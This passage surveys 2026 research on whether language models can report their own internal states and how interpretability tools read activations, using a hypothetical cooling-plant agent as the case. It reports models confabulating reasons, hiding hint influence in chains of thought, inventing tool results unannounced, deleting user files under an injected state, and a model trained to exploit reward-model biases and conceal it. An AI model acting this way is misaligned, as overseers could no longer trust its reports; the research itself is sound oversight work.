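- In later layers, the model sometimes denied an injection, wrote the word, and only then reported something odd.
- With random vectors in place of concepts, the model needed a much stronger injection to report anything, and then did so in only 9 of 100 trials.
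- Models without the later stages of training raised many false alarms and showed no net ability to detect injections.

Some denials contradicted themselves by mentioning the injected concept. With "ocean" injected, the model wrote that it detected no injected thought and that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." An operator might learn more from such a stray phrase than from the denial.

A successful trial confirms only that the model detected something and named it correctly. Opus 4.1 also described injected thoughts as "overly intense" or as standing out unnaturally, but the experiment cannot show whether those details were true.

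Lindsey also tested something closer to the operator's question. The researchers forced the model to answer "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called it an accident. If they injected the vector for "bread" into the activations from before the forced word, the model often accepted the word as intended and invented a reason for it. Injecting a vector for an unrelated word did not have this effect, nor did injecting the "bread" vector after the forced word. The model's answer about whether it had meant the word therefore depended on its earlier activations, even though it made up the reason. The cooling agent could likewise be right that it had meant to write "HOLD" but wrong about why.

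### Asking about something that has already happened

In Lindsey's main experiment, the injection was still active while the model replied, but operators usually ask about a model's internal state afterwards. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Latent Introspection*, using a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen. They injected a concept while the model processed an earlier, scripted exchange, then switched the injection off before asking about it. The model could detect the injection only through the stored results of that earlier processing, which it uses whenever it writes a new token.

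When the researchers asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, it gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. They then added a document to the prompt that explained how a model could have access to its earlier states. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the information was already present in the model's earlier layers. They applied the model's last step, which turns activations into word probabilities, to those layers. The probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100% around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers. They suspect that training may teach models to deny such things, but did not test this.

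Operators can apply the earlier alarm calculation to these rates. The table gives each answer's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the answer is after an injection than without one.

| Model and question | "Yes" after an injection | "Yes" with no injection | Likelihood ratio of "yes" | Likelihood ratio of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1, told about injections | about 20% | 0 of 100 | about 7 or more | 0.8 |
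| Opus 4.1, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" | 42% | 20% | 2.1 | 0.73 |
| Qwen, asked directly | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen, with the explanatory document | 39.9% | 0.8% | 50 | 0.61 |

The top row counts only replies that also named the right concept. Its ratio of 7 assumes a false-alarm rate of 3%, about the highest rate that is plausible given 0 false alarms in 100. Denials are weak evidence in every case. If an operator thought there was a 10% chance that something had disturbed the agent's computation, a "no" would leave that chance between 6% and 10%, whichever question the operator had asked. The strength of a "yes" as evidence depends on the wording. It would raise the chance to 14% with the direct question to Qwen and to 85% with the document.

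The second row is closest to what an operator might ask without preparation. The model said "yes" about twice as often after an injection, but its reply in only 2 of 50 trials suggested that it had detected the injected concept.

No wording works for every model. With Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. Qwen answered more accurately when asked vaguely whether some concept seemed particularly salient than when given a correct description of the injection, and its accuracy was highest when the vague question was combined with meaningless filler text. Some of the effect may also come from general uncertainty. Injections barely changed Qwen's answers to plain factual questions, but they shifted its answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points.

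### Information that does not reach the answer

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no sign that eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters could report changes to their own computation. Ferrara altered a model's computation while it worked on ordinary benchmark questions, asked it whether anything had changed, and compared the replies with those from unaltered runs. Over 11,216 paired trials, the replies scored 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

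The models' activations contained information about whether a run had been altered. Probes trained on these activations could tell altered runs from unaltered ones with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. A model that Ferrara trained for the task classified all 200 test runs correctly. One of the Qwen models always gave the same answer when asked whether anything had changed, but it gave lower confidence when something had. That confidence scored 0.647, so it carried a little of the information missing from the answer.

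Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found a possible reason for this gap. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or at none, and asked the model for the position. On average, the three models they tested identified it in 44% to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. Thirty-two attention heads in the middle layers, which the researchers call gate heads, influenced whether the model reported any position. One or two others in a later layer, called router heads, helped select which position it reported.

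When the researchers gave the gate heads values from a run without an injection, the model tended to answer "none" even though the router heads still had the location. When the gate heads carried an injection at one position and the router heads carried one at another, the model usually named the router heads' position. A model can therefore report no change while information about the change is present a few layers away.

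The accuracy figures are somewhat inflated, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. False alarms also depended on arbitrary details of how the ten positions were labeled. In trials without an injection, the Llama model correctly answered "none" 97% of the time when the labels were letters in their usual order, but only 13% of the time when they were digits in shuffled order.

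Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, question how much such successes mean. They injected a change into one of nine sentences inside OLMo 3, an open model with published copies from many stages of its training. Early in training, a simple probe could identify the altered sentence with 98.3% accuracy, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. In the finished base model, the probe reached 99.1% and the model's answers 89.6%. But a probe also did much better than chance in an untrained network with random weights. An injection apparently leaves a trace that is very easy to find, so a model could find it without any general ability to inspect its own computation. The model's success also depended heavily on the layer, with accuracy falling from 89.6% for injections at layer 0 to 37.7% at layer 6.

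### An injected pain state

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) studied a fault that changes what an agent does, which is more worrying than one that leaves only a trace. Other researchers had found a pattern in the activations of open models that distinguishes descriptions of pain from similar descriptions of fear and sadness. Adding this pattern made models choose harmful actions. The pattern is called "pain", but the experiments do not show that a model feels anything.

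Ferrara added the pattern to Llama and Qwen models while they worked on 120 neutral tasks. Each model then had to say what had changed, choosing from pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional content, or nothing. The pattern also altered the words of the task answers, so a model might have guessed the change by rereading them. Ferrara therefore repeated the question with the same altered text but without the pattern. Other controls were runs with no change and runs with random patterns that disturbed the output equally.

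The models almost never reported the state. The smaller models were tested across 108 combinations of model, emotion, wording and strength. In 106, the state never produced a correct report that the text alone had not also produced, and in the other two it did so once each. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, never named pain in 2,880 trials. Yet a probe could distinguish pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy at the point where the report began.

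The state also affected behaviour. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, the largest model deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain pattern, compared with 16% to 29% with the sadness pattern.

Asking while the pattern was still active hardly helped. At about the strength used in the original research, models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. At a higher strength, Llama named it in 37.8% of reports about itself, but also in 38.3% of its judgements of a neutral passage supposedly written by someone else. The pattern affected everything the model wrote, and the self-reports contained no extra information. For sadness and fear, models in some conditions named the emotion more often about themselves than about the passage.

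The models may have been right not to choose "pain", because in a separate check the pattern made Llama write that it was guilty, stupid or worthless, and never produced a word for physical pain. But a poor label can't be the whole explanation, because the largest model, in its standard form, answered in all 17,640 of its reports that nothing had changed. Ferrara also trained models to report the state, and they named it correctly in every test on new tasks. The training hardly carried over to other states, which the models named correctly in at most 6% of trials.

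An outside reader was better than self-report at identifying pain. When an unaltered model read the strongly affected answers as someone else's writing, it identified pain in 15% to 79% of them, depending on which model had written them. For the cooling agent, this suggests having a second model or a person check its recent ordinary messages for changes in tone, even if the agent says nothing is wrong.

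### Conflicting results and natural faults

Lindsey found some introspection, while Ferrara found almost none. Part of the difference may come from the models, since Opus 4.1, which Lindsey tested, is far more capable than the ones Ferrara tested. Size can't explain all of it, because Pearson-Vogel and colleagues obtained clear detections from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model similar to the one that denied everything in the pain study. But their model also denied nearly everything when asked the direct question.

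Training also matters. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe research by Macar and others in which switching off the activations behind refusals raised a model's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. The studies agree more than their titles suggest. Information about a disturbance is usually present inside the model, but whether it reaches the answer depends on the model, its training and the question.

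Researchers disagree more about what a successful report proves. Lindsey treats correct naming of the concept as important evidence. Other researchers, also discussed by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, found that models detect a disturbance much more reliably than they identify it. They also found that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a similar change to their input. Such a model might correctly report that something is wrong but misidentify it. Zou and colleagues answer that detecting an anomaly is a form of introspection, provided that the report is grounded and internal. An operator would benefit from knowing that something is wrong, even if the model's explanation of the cause weren't useful.

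A more basic limit of all these experiments is that an injection is unlike most faults. Rubin and colleagues added vectors four times as long as the model's typical activations. If a stuck sensor gives the cooling agent a wrong pressure, the agent processes that number as it would any other, and its activations may contain nothing unusual to detect. An injection is probably more like a fault in the software that runs the model, such as the server setup that apparently garbled R1's reasoning. Rubin and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to normal operation, and Lindsey gives the same caution.

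There is less evidence on natural states. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, studied models that divide some layers into "experts" and send each token to a few of them. The question of which expert ranked highest for a given word has one correct answer, out of as many as 256. Geiping argues that ordinary models can't answer it accurately because they never see their own activations during training. After he trained several models on labels taken from their own current computation, they answered far better than chance, even about words in earlier messages. When two experts were nearly tied, the trained model named one of the two but was effectively guessing which ranked higher. A developer could perhaps train an agent this way to report particular internal facts, but only facts the developer had thought of before the fault occurred.

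Other experiments test whether a model has any information about itself that an outsider with the same data lacks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports mixed results. For instance, models' statements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

### Planted hints

A chain of thought is also a kind of self-report, because readers take it as an account of how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness is how closely that account matches the real process, and researchers commonly measure it by planting a hint in the prompt.

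*CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version of the experiment, in which researchers take open-ended questions that a model answers correctly and add a hint that suggests a wrong answer. If the model switches to that wrong answer, the hint is very probably the cause, since a model is unlikely to arrive at the same wrong answer by chance. Another model then reads the reasoning and judges whether it mentions the hint's influence. If hints changed 50 answers and the reasoning mentioned this in 10 cases, the score would be 20%.

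*Agentic Large Language Models* covers earlier experiments in which models used hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their chains of thought. When asked to explain a biased answer, the models generally justified it without mentioning the bias.

How much a model's reasoning reveals depends on the type of hint it receives. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) repeated a 2025 experiment with eleven models. A simple hint gave the answer in a block of metadata, while a complex hint gave a calculation whose result identified the answer. The reasoning stayed revealing when the model had to compute something to use the hint, and this effect held across the models.

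Rates from different studies are hard to compare. The judge for the simple hints counted any reference to the supplied answer, while *CRoS* counted only reasoning in which the model acknowledged that the hint had influenced the result. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that the same model's faithfulness can also vary with how researchers deliver the cue.

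In the cooling hall, a maintenance note calling valve 3 unreliable would work like a simple hint. The agent could write "HOLD" because of the note but cite the pressure as its reason. If it had to combine six readings to infer a leak, the steps would be more likely to appear in its reasoning. They may become less likely to appear as models become able to do more tasks without a chain of thought, as GPT-6 Astra can.

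### What to ask the agent

Questions are most useful to an operator when the answers point to something the operator can check. Asking "Which reading or message came just before this?" might produce the name of a gauge or a line in the transcript. The answer may be a reconstruction, but the operator can look at the gauge in a minute, and that check doesn't depend on how the system produced its answer.

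Asking a model why it wrote something can lead it to invent a reason, as the experiments with addition, the forced word "bread" and the planted hints all show. Asking what a phrase means may work no better, since o3 could only guess at the meaning of its own odd words. A model trained on human judgments of its answers may also have learned to give explanations that people find convincing, which is again the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A detailed answer deserves no more trust than a short one, because experiments can confirm the details less often than the rest of the answer.

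Models' reports are still hard to interpret when they are given as numbers. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate their own happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness from 0 to 9 at each turn of 800 conversations. They compared each rating with readings from a probe for the same state, taken before and after the question. Where ratings and readings had a clear positive association, the readings taken after the question explained 13.6% of the variation in the ratings, while those taken before explained only 2%. Over the conversations, the probe readings for happiness, interest and focus fell while the models' ratings of them rose. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, were no better at reporting their state from before the question.

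When the researchers pushed the model's activations along a probe's direction, the matching rating usually moved the same way, so the ratings were at least partly tied to the activations. But asking for a rating shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a neutral question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as much. A probe is imperfect and may detect the tone of the text more than any lasting state. Even so, an operator who asks "How confident are you in that warning?" may get a number that describes the model after it read the question rather than when it wrote the warning.

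Repeated questions make an agent's reports harder to interpret. If the operator asks "Is the pipe leaking?" and the agent agrees, later answers will probably mention a leak because the word is already in the context. Five consistent answers in one conversation are then little better evidence than one. A leading question can also introduce an idea that was not in the transcript before, and an investigator who reads the record later may not be able to tell where the idea came from.

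Martorell and Bianchi avoided this by keeping their questions out of the main conversation. Engineers can do the same with the cooling agent by saving the transcript before anyone asks a question, loading it into several copies of the model that can't control the equipment, and asking each copy one neutrally worded question. Running the saved text through the same model should nearly reproduce the original activations, although Geiping notes that small numerical differences can change some internal choices.

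The engineers should also ask the same question of copies loaded with transcripts from uneventful days. If those copies describe a pressure problem too, the answer comes from habit or from the question itself. The engineers can then ask a different model that reads only the transcript. If it gives the same explanation, the agent has added nothing that a careful reader couldn't have found. If only the agent's copies keep naming one gauge, something in the agent may be responsible, and the engineers should check that gauge first.

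## Tests of tools that read a model's internal state

An agent asked about "HOLD. NOT SAFE." may describe the transcript rather than whatever produced the phrase. Engineers who have the model's weights can look at its activations instead. The simplest tools turn activations into a list of words or a single number, and the most elaborate produce several paragraphs of English describing the activations. The paragraphs are easier to read, but they contain many more claims that could be wrong.

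### The logit lens

At its last layer, a model turns activations into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies this final step to an earlier layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W<sub>U</sub> · norm(h))

Here h is the list of activations for one token at one layer. The function "norm" rescales the list, the matrix W<sub>U</sub> gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

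Engineers could apply the lens just before the first "HOLD" and get a ranked list of words for each layer. If "leak" ranked high in the middle layers and "HOLD" only in the last few layers, they would have a reason to look for a leak. Just before the twentieth "HOLD", the lists would probably contain little besides the next word of the phrase.

Yao and colleagues used a related measurement to decide where to look for repetition features. They gave models text such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack" and calculated how much each layer pushed the prediction towards "Jack" rather than "Jackson". The middle and final layers contributed most.

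The lens can find information that never reaches the output. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used it to find a strong "yes" around layer 60 of a model that then answered "no". But the lens assumes that earlier layers store information in the same form as the last one. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) say in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that this makes its results in earlier layers uninterpretable. So a meaningless list doesn't show that the layer contains nothing relevant.

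### Linear probes

A linear probe tests for one property that engineers have chosen in advance. To build one for leaks, they would collect activations from past hours with and without a leak. Software would then find the weights w and the constant b that best separate the two groups in this formula:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(w·h + b)</sup>)

The term w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The rest of the formula converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. For the cooling agent, the probe might output 0.94 for "leak" just before the first "HOLD".

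A probe can learn the wrong property. If most past leaks happened on hot days, a probe for leaks may partly detect hot weather. Geiping points out that a probe is an interpretation fitted to data, and that for some internal states there is no objective signal to check it against.

In the introspection experiments, one of Ferrara's probes detected altered runs with 95.8% accuracy, but a probe used by Rubin and colleagues did better than chance even in an untrained network. High accuracy shows that the information can be recovered from the activations, but the model may not use it.

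Probes need so little compute that they can run continuously, so false alarms matter. Suppose a leak probe produced one reading an hour and was 95.8% accurate both when a fault was present and when it wasn't. If a fault were present in 1 hour of every 1,000, the probe would raise a false alarm about once a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be true. Engineers could raise the alarm threshold, but they would then miss more faults.

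The same probe would be more useful as a second opinion on the agent's message if the two were independent given the true state of the equipment. Its likelihood ratio of about 23 would then raise the chance of a fault from 8.7% after the message to 68%. But they almost certainly aren't independent, because both depend on the same activations. A bad sensor reading that misled the agent would probably make the probe wrong too.

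### Sparse autoencoders

With a sparse autoencoder, engineers don't have to choose a property in advance. This small network breaks activations into features, the patterns that Yao and colleagues amplified and switched off in their work on repetition. It first calculates how active each feature is, then uses the active features to rebuild the original activations:

f = ReLU(W<sub>enc</sub> · h + b<sub>enc</sub>)

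ĥ = b<sub>dec</sub> + f<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + …

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features have a value of zero. Each d is one feature's pattern of activations, W<sub>enc</sub>, b<sub>enc</sub> and b<sub>dec</sub> are learned values, and ĥ is the rebuilt copy of h. Training rewards a close copy and penalises using many features at once.

A person or another model labels each feature by looking at the texts where it is most active, then tests how well the label predicts the feature's activity on other text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains that this test can't show whether a label describes what the feature does or something that usually accompanies it. For example, at "HOLD. NOT SAFE.", the tool might list a feature labelled "danger warnings" that actually responds to any short sentence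 in capitals. The dictionary of features may also have gaps, so a missing feature is weak evidence that the model lacked the corresponding state.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph estimates which features contributed to which others, and how strongly, as a model produced a particular word. A list of active features doesn't show this. Šekrst and Geld describe researchers asking Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

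The researchers built the graph from a replacement model, a second network trained to imitate the original but made of parts that people can read. The graph describes the original only indirectly. Two networks can give the same outputs but work differently inside, so a path in the graph may not exist in the original model. The Sacramento test reduces this worry because the answer came from the original model, although the features came from the replacement.

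For the cooling agent, a graph might link "HOLD" to a feature for low pressure that is active at the reading from pump 3. Or it might link "HOLD" mainly to earlier copies of the same word, which would be evidence of a repetition loop.

### Activation decoders

An activation decoder uses a language model to describe another model's activations in words. The simplest version, Patchscopes, needs no training if the decoder is a copy of the model under study. Engineers take the activations for one token and insert them into the decoder while it processes an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the city is", which the decoder then completes. For the cooling agent, the unfinished sentence might be "The fault is in".

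LatentQA trains a decoder to answer questions about a model's activations. Researchers give the model an instruction, record its activations and write questions whose answers follow from the instruction. Activation oracles extend this approach with a wider range of training tasks. Engineers could ask either kind of decoder "Does the agent think that a pipe is leaking?", but the question itself suggests an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that simple rewordings of a question changed the scores of the activation oracles they trained by up to 10%. One oracle also invented a reason about memorable brand names when asked about electronic locks.

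Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), uses no questions. It has two parts. A verbaliser turns activations h into a few short paragraphs z, and a reconstructor tries to recover h from the text alone. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

R is the reconstructor and E is the average over many activations. The share of variation in the activations that R recovers from the English text is 1 minus the ratio of L to the error of always guessing the average activation. NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

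This objective does not require the text to be readable or true. The researchers therefore first train the verbaliser on Claude's summaries of ordinary documents, then penalise it for moving far from that style. In early experiments without the first step, some runs produced garbled text while the reconstructions still improved.

An NLA reading taken before the first "HOLD" might include the claims that the text resembles an industrial log, that a warning about coolant pressure will follow, and that a technician named Harris has reported a leak. The first two might be right even if Harris did not exist.

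#### How many of the claims are true

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four NLAs released by Anthropic. One language model saw only the explanation, answered questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense, and picked the true continuation from ten candidates. A second language model compared each claim in the explanation with the text.

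| Model whose activations the NLA describes | Questions answered correctly | Correct continuation chosen | Claims the text did not support or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

An explanation can be useful as a whole even though most of its individual claims are unsupported. For example, one explanation of a sentence about a performer whose real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell correctly indicated that the sentence was giving his real name, but gave that name as Kristopher Ellis, then Tracy Ellzell.

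When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs, unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common as reconstruction improved. Changing the training objective slowed the increase but did not stop it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, so the increase may depend on the model or on the method of counting.

A claim that the text doesn't support could still be true of the activations. The post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* therefore calls strange claims "implausible" rather than false. If an NLA mentions dogs while the model reads a baking recipe, the description is probably wrong, but nobody can rule out that the model's computation involved dogs. In the cooling agent's case, engineers can check "a technician named Harris" against the transcript in seconds, but they have no such check for "the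 agent believes that a pipe is leaking".

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether an autoencoder's explanations contain enough detail to distinguish a true account from a similar false one. The judge was the autoencoder's own reconstructor, which should interpret the explanations at least as well as a person. It ranked the true account above accounts of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the false account differed from the true one in a single claim, it ranked the true one higher only 60.2% of the time. That result comes from 35 comparisons and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so it could easily be due to guessing.

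The test covered one released NLA and only claims that could be checked against the conversation. Still, the operator has to know whether to isolate pump 3 or pump 4, and that depends on a single claim about which pump the leak is behind.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to look for broad themes and for claims that recur in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens, because such claims are more often true. Recurrence may be weaker evidence in a repetition loop, because the same words in the same order are likely to produce similar activations, and the same mistaken claim could recur in all forty lines. Comparing tokens from before the first line would be safer.

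#### Whether a decoder adds anything to the transcript

A decoder can answer correctly without revealing anything about the model's own processing. It may recover the original text from the activations and then reason about that text, as an engineer reading the transcript would.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested decoders on six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses. They compared the decoders with an ordinary language model that saw the original text and the question but no activations. With Llama 3, the text-only model and LatentQA both averaged 64% correct, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral, the text-only model averaged 68%, LatentQA 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

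The researchers then trained another model to rebuild the original text from the activations. A language model given only the rebuilt text did about as well as the LatentQA method on most questions. In further experiments, the decoder had learned facts that the model under study had not, and it often used those facts to answer. A decoder trained on many manuals might therefore answer "coolant leak" because such warnings usually mean that, regardless of what had happened inside the agent.

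These experiments didn't test NLAs, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a language model with the full text would probably also score well on most of their accuracy tests. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for information that a model has but can't state. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA explanations of its activations than from the text itself, so the explanations brought out information that asking Qwen directly did not. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen. If engineers have a stronger model, giving it the transcript may be more useful than decoding the weaker model's activations.

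*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to the operator's question of why a model wrote something. The researchers collected many cases in which they had edited a prompt and measured the effect. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

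In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript from Gemma or Qwen and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. In some trials, Opus could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions over the transcript alone for either model, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't benefit from them either. The tools did change some predictions, but misleading readings cancelled out the helpful ones. NLA explanations usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

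This is strong evidence against relying on current tools to find the cause of an ordinary mistake, but weaker evidence about deliberate concealment, where the transcript may omit what the engineers need. Bazzani and Mossing also gave Qwen clerical tasks it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without saying so. Some NLA explanations of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records", but the scores varied too much between training runs to compare versions of the NLA tool.

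### The J-space

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a corrected version of the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in one layer's activations affects the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over token positions and 1,000 prompts. The result for each layer is a matrix J, which translates that layer's activations into the form that the last layer uses:

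J-lens(h) = softmax(W<sub>U</sub> · norm(J · h))

The J-lens uses an averaged term, J, which the logit lens leaves out. Because J is an average, the J-lens lists words that the activations would tend to make the model say in general, even if it won't say them in the current text. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

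Each word in a model's vocabulary has its own direction in the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few of these directions the J-space. They argue that it works as a shared workspace that many parts of the model use for reasoning. When they suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. Their claim is about how the model uses information, and they take no position on whether a model has experiences.

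If this is right, the J-lens is a better tool than the logit lens for finding the agent's unstated reasoning. Before the first "HOLD", it might list "leak", "pressure" and "stop". But the list wouldn't show how the agent was using those concepts. "Leak" could appear because the agent has concluded that there is a leak, because it has ruled one out, or because the last maintenance note mentioned one. The basic method also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, so it might show "pump" but not which pump. In roughly the first third of the layers, its output is mostly noise.

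### Causal checks

These readings only show correlations until someone changes the activations and checks whether the output changes. Suppose the probe's value for "leak" is high whenever the agent writes "HOLD". The agent may write "HOLD" because it has computed that there is a leak, or something else, such as an alarm code in the log, may cause both the high value and the word.

Engineers can test whether the state helps cause the model to write "HOLD" by removing the state. They return to the token before the first "HOLD", subtract the part of the activations that points in the leak direction, and let the model continue. If h is the original activation vector and u is the leak direction scaled to length 1, the new activations are h − (h·u)u. Engineers can also add the direction on an uneventful day, using h + λu with a chosen strength λ. If removing the direction stops the phrase and adding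 it produces the phrase, the state probably has a causal role.

Another method is activation patching, in which engineers replace selected activations in one run with those from another. Zou and colleagues used it to identify the gate and router heads. When they redirected the router heads' attention to a different position, the model reported that position more often than any other. But supplying router values from an altered run did not fully restore the reports, so these heads were only part of the mechanism.

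The checks need controls because a large change can disrupt the model enough to stop it from producing any given phrase. Engineers should also remove a random direction of the same size and confirm that the agent can still do its ordinary work.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested an NLA by editing an explanation it produced. Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the NLA's explanation suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed every part of the explanation that concerned the rabbit to fit a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. This worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

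In another experiment, the model had to name an odd number, but its instructions said that even numbers earned a reward. It usually gave even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and added the resulting difference to the model's internal state. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. The researchers concluded that the NLA had found the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld object that the state could equally be a copy of the instruction or a tendency towards even numbers, since each would respond to the same change. The result also depended on small details of the setup, and the original behaviour apparently could not be reproduced through Anthropic's public service.

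A successful causal check therefore shows that a state affects the output, but not that the state's label is right or that the pipe is leaking. If a stuck sensor has led the agent to conclude that there is a leak, removing the leak state will stop the warning just as it would if the leak were real.

### What engineers could use in an emergency

Operators who buy access to a commercial model usually have neither its weights nor its activations, so only the developer could take these readings. If the site runs an open model on its own servers, engineers can save the activations as the agent works, or nearly reproduce them later by feeding the saved transcript back in. One layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per token, so saving that layer for a million tokens would take about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per activation.

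The next table compares the tools for a site that has the model's weights. The times are rough estimates for a first reading once everything is prepared, and they exclude the causal check.

| Method | Preparation | Work for one reading | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled examples of the state | One multiplication per activation | Immediate |
| Logit lens | None | A matrix multiplication per layer | Seconds |
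| J-lens | One matrix per layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts | Two matrix multiplications per layer | Seconds |
| Sparse autoencoder | Training, then labelling the features | Two matrix multiplications, then reading labels | Minutes |
| NLA | Training two language models | About 500 tokens of text per activation | Minutes |
| Attribution graph | Training a replacement model | Building and studying a graph for each prompt | Hours |
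| Prompt edits | None | 5 to 15 experiments with 30 responses each | Minutes to hours |

An NLA has to be trained before an alarm, since the main stage of training one for Gemma-3-27B took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues 1.5 days on 16 high-end processors. An existing NLA may still work after minor changes to the model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues reused NLAs on lightly retrained versions of four models and saw a noticeable loss of reconstruction quality only in the largest.

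Reading an explanation of every token is also impractical. If "HOLD. NOT SAFE." takes six tokens, explanations of all forty lines would total about 120,000 tokens, the length of a long novel. Explaining only ten well-chosen tokens from before the first line would produce about 5,000. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over longer stretches to save work. This helped them find invented results, which left traces throughout a passage, but made them more likely to miss a secret word that showed up mainly at the start of a reply.

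Attribution graphs are too slow for the first response. In 2025, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reported that they take a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Editing prompts requires no access to the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1 to $2 on each complete investigation, and cheaper models could do the work for less than a tenth of that. Since the tools that read internal state gave no advantage in predicting the results of such edits, engineers with limited time should usually make the edits first.

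#### Evidence from audits

The best-known test of a full investigation is a 2025 auditing game in which investigators look for the hidden objective of a model that its developers deliberately misaligned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues adapted the game for AI investigators. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on material that included invented research on 52 biases in the systems that score AI answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. An investigator succeeded if it established in its report that the model knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon.

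Investigators with an NLA could do this without seeing any of the training material. In a typical success, the investigator got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found NLA explanations that mentioned known biases in reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, because they showed features for individual habits such as chocolate but not the idea that connected them. When investigators could search only the early training material, a plain search worked well and the NLA did not improve the results.

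The results also depended on which layer the tool read. An NLA for a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned the scoring systems, but one for a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. An engineer who found no mention of a leak would therefore have to consider whether the tool was reading the wrong layer.

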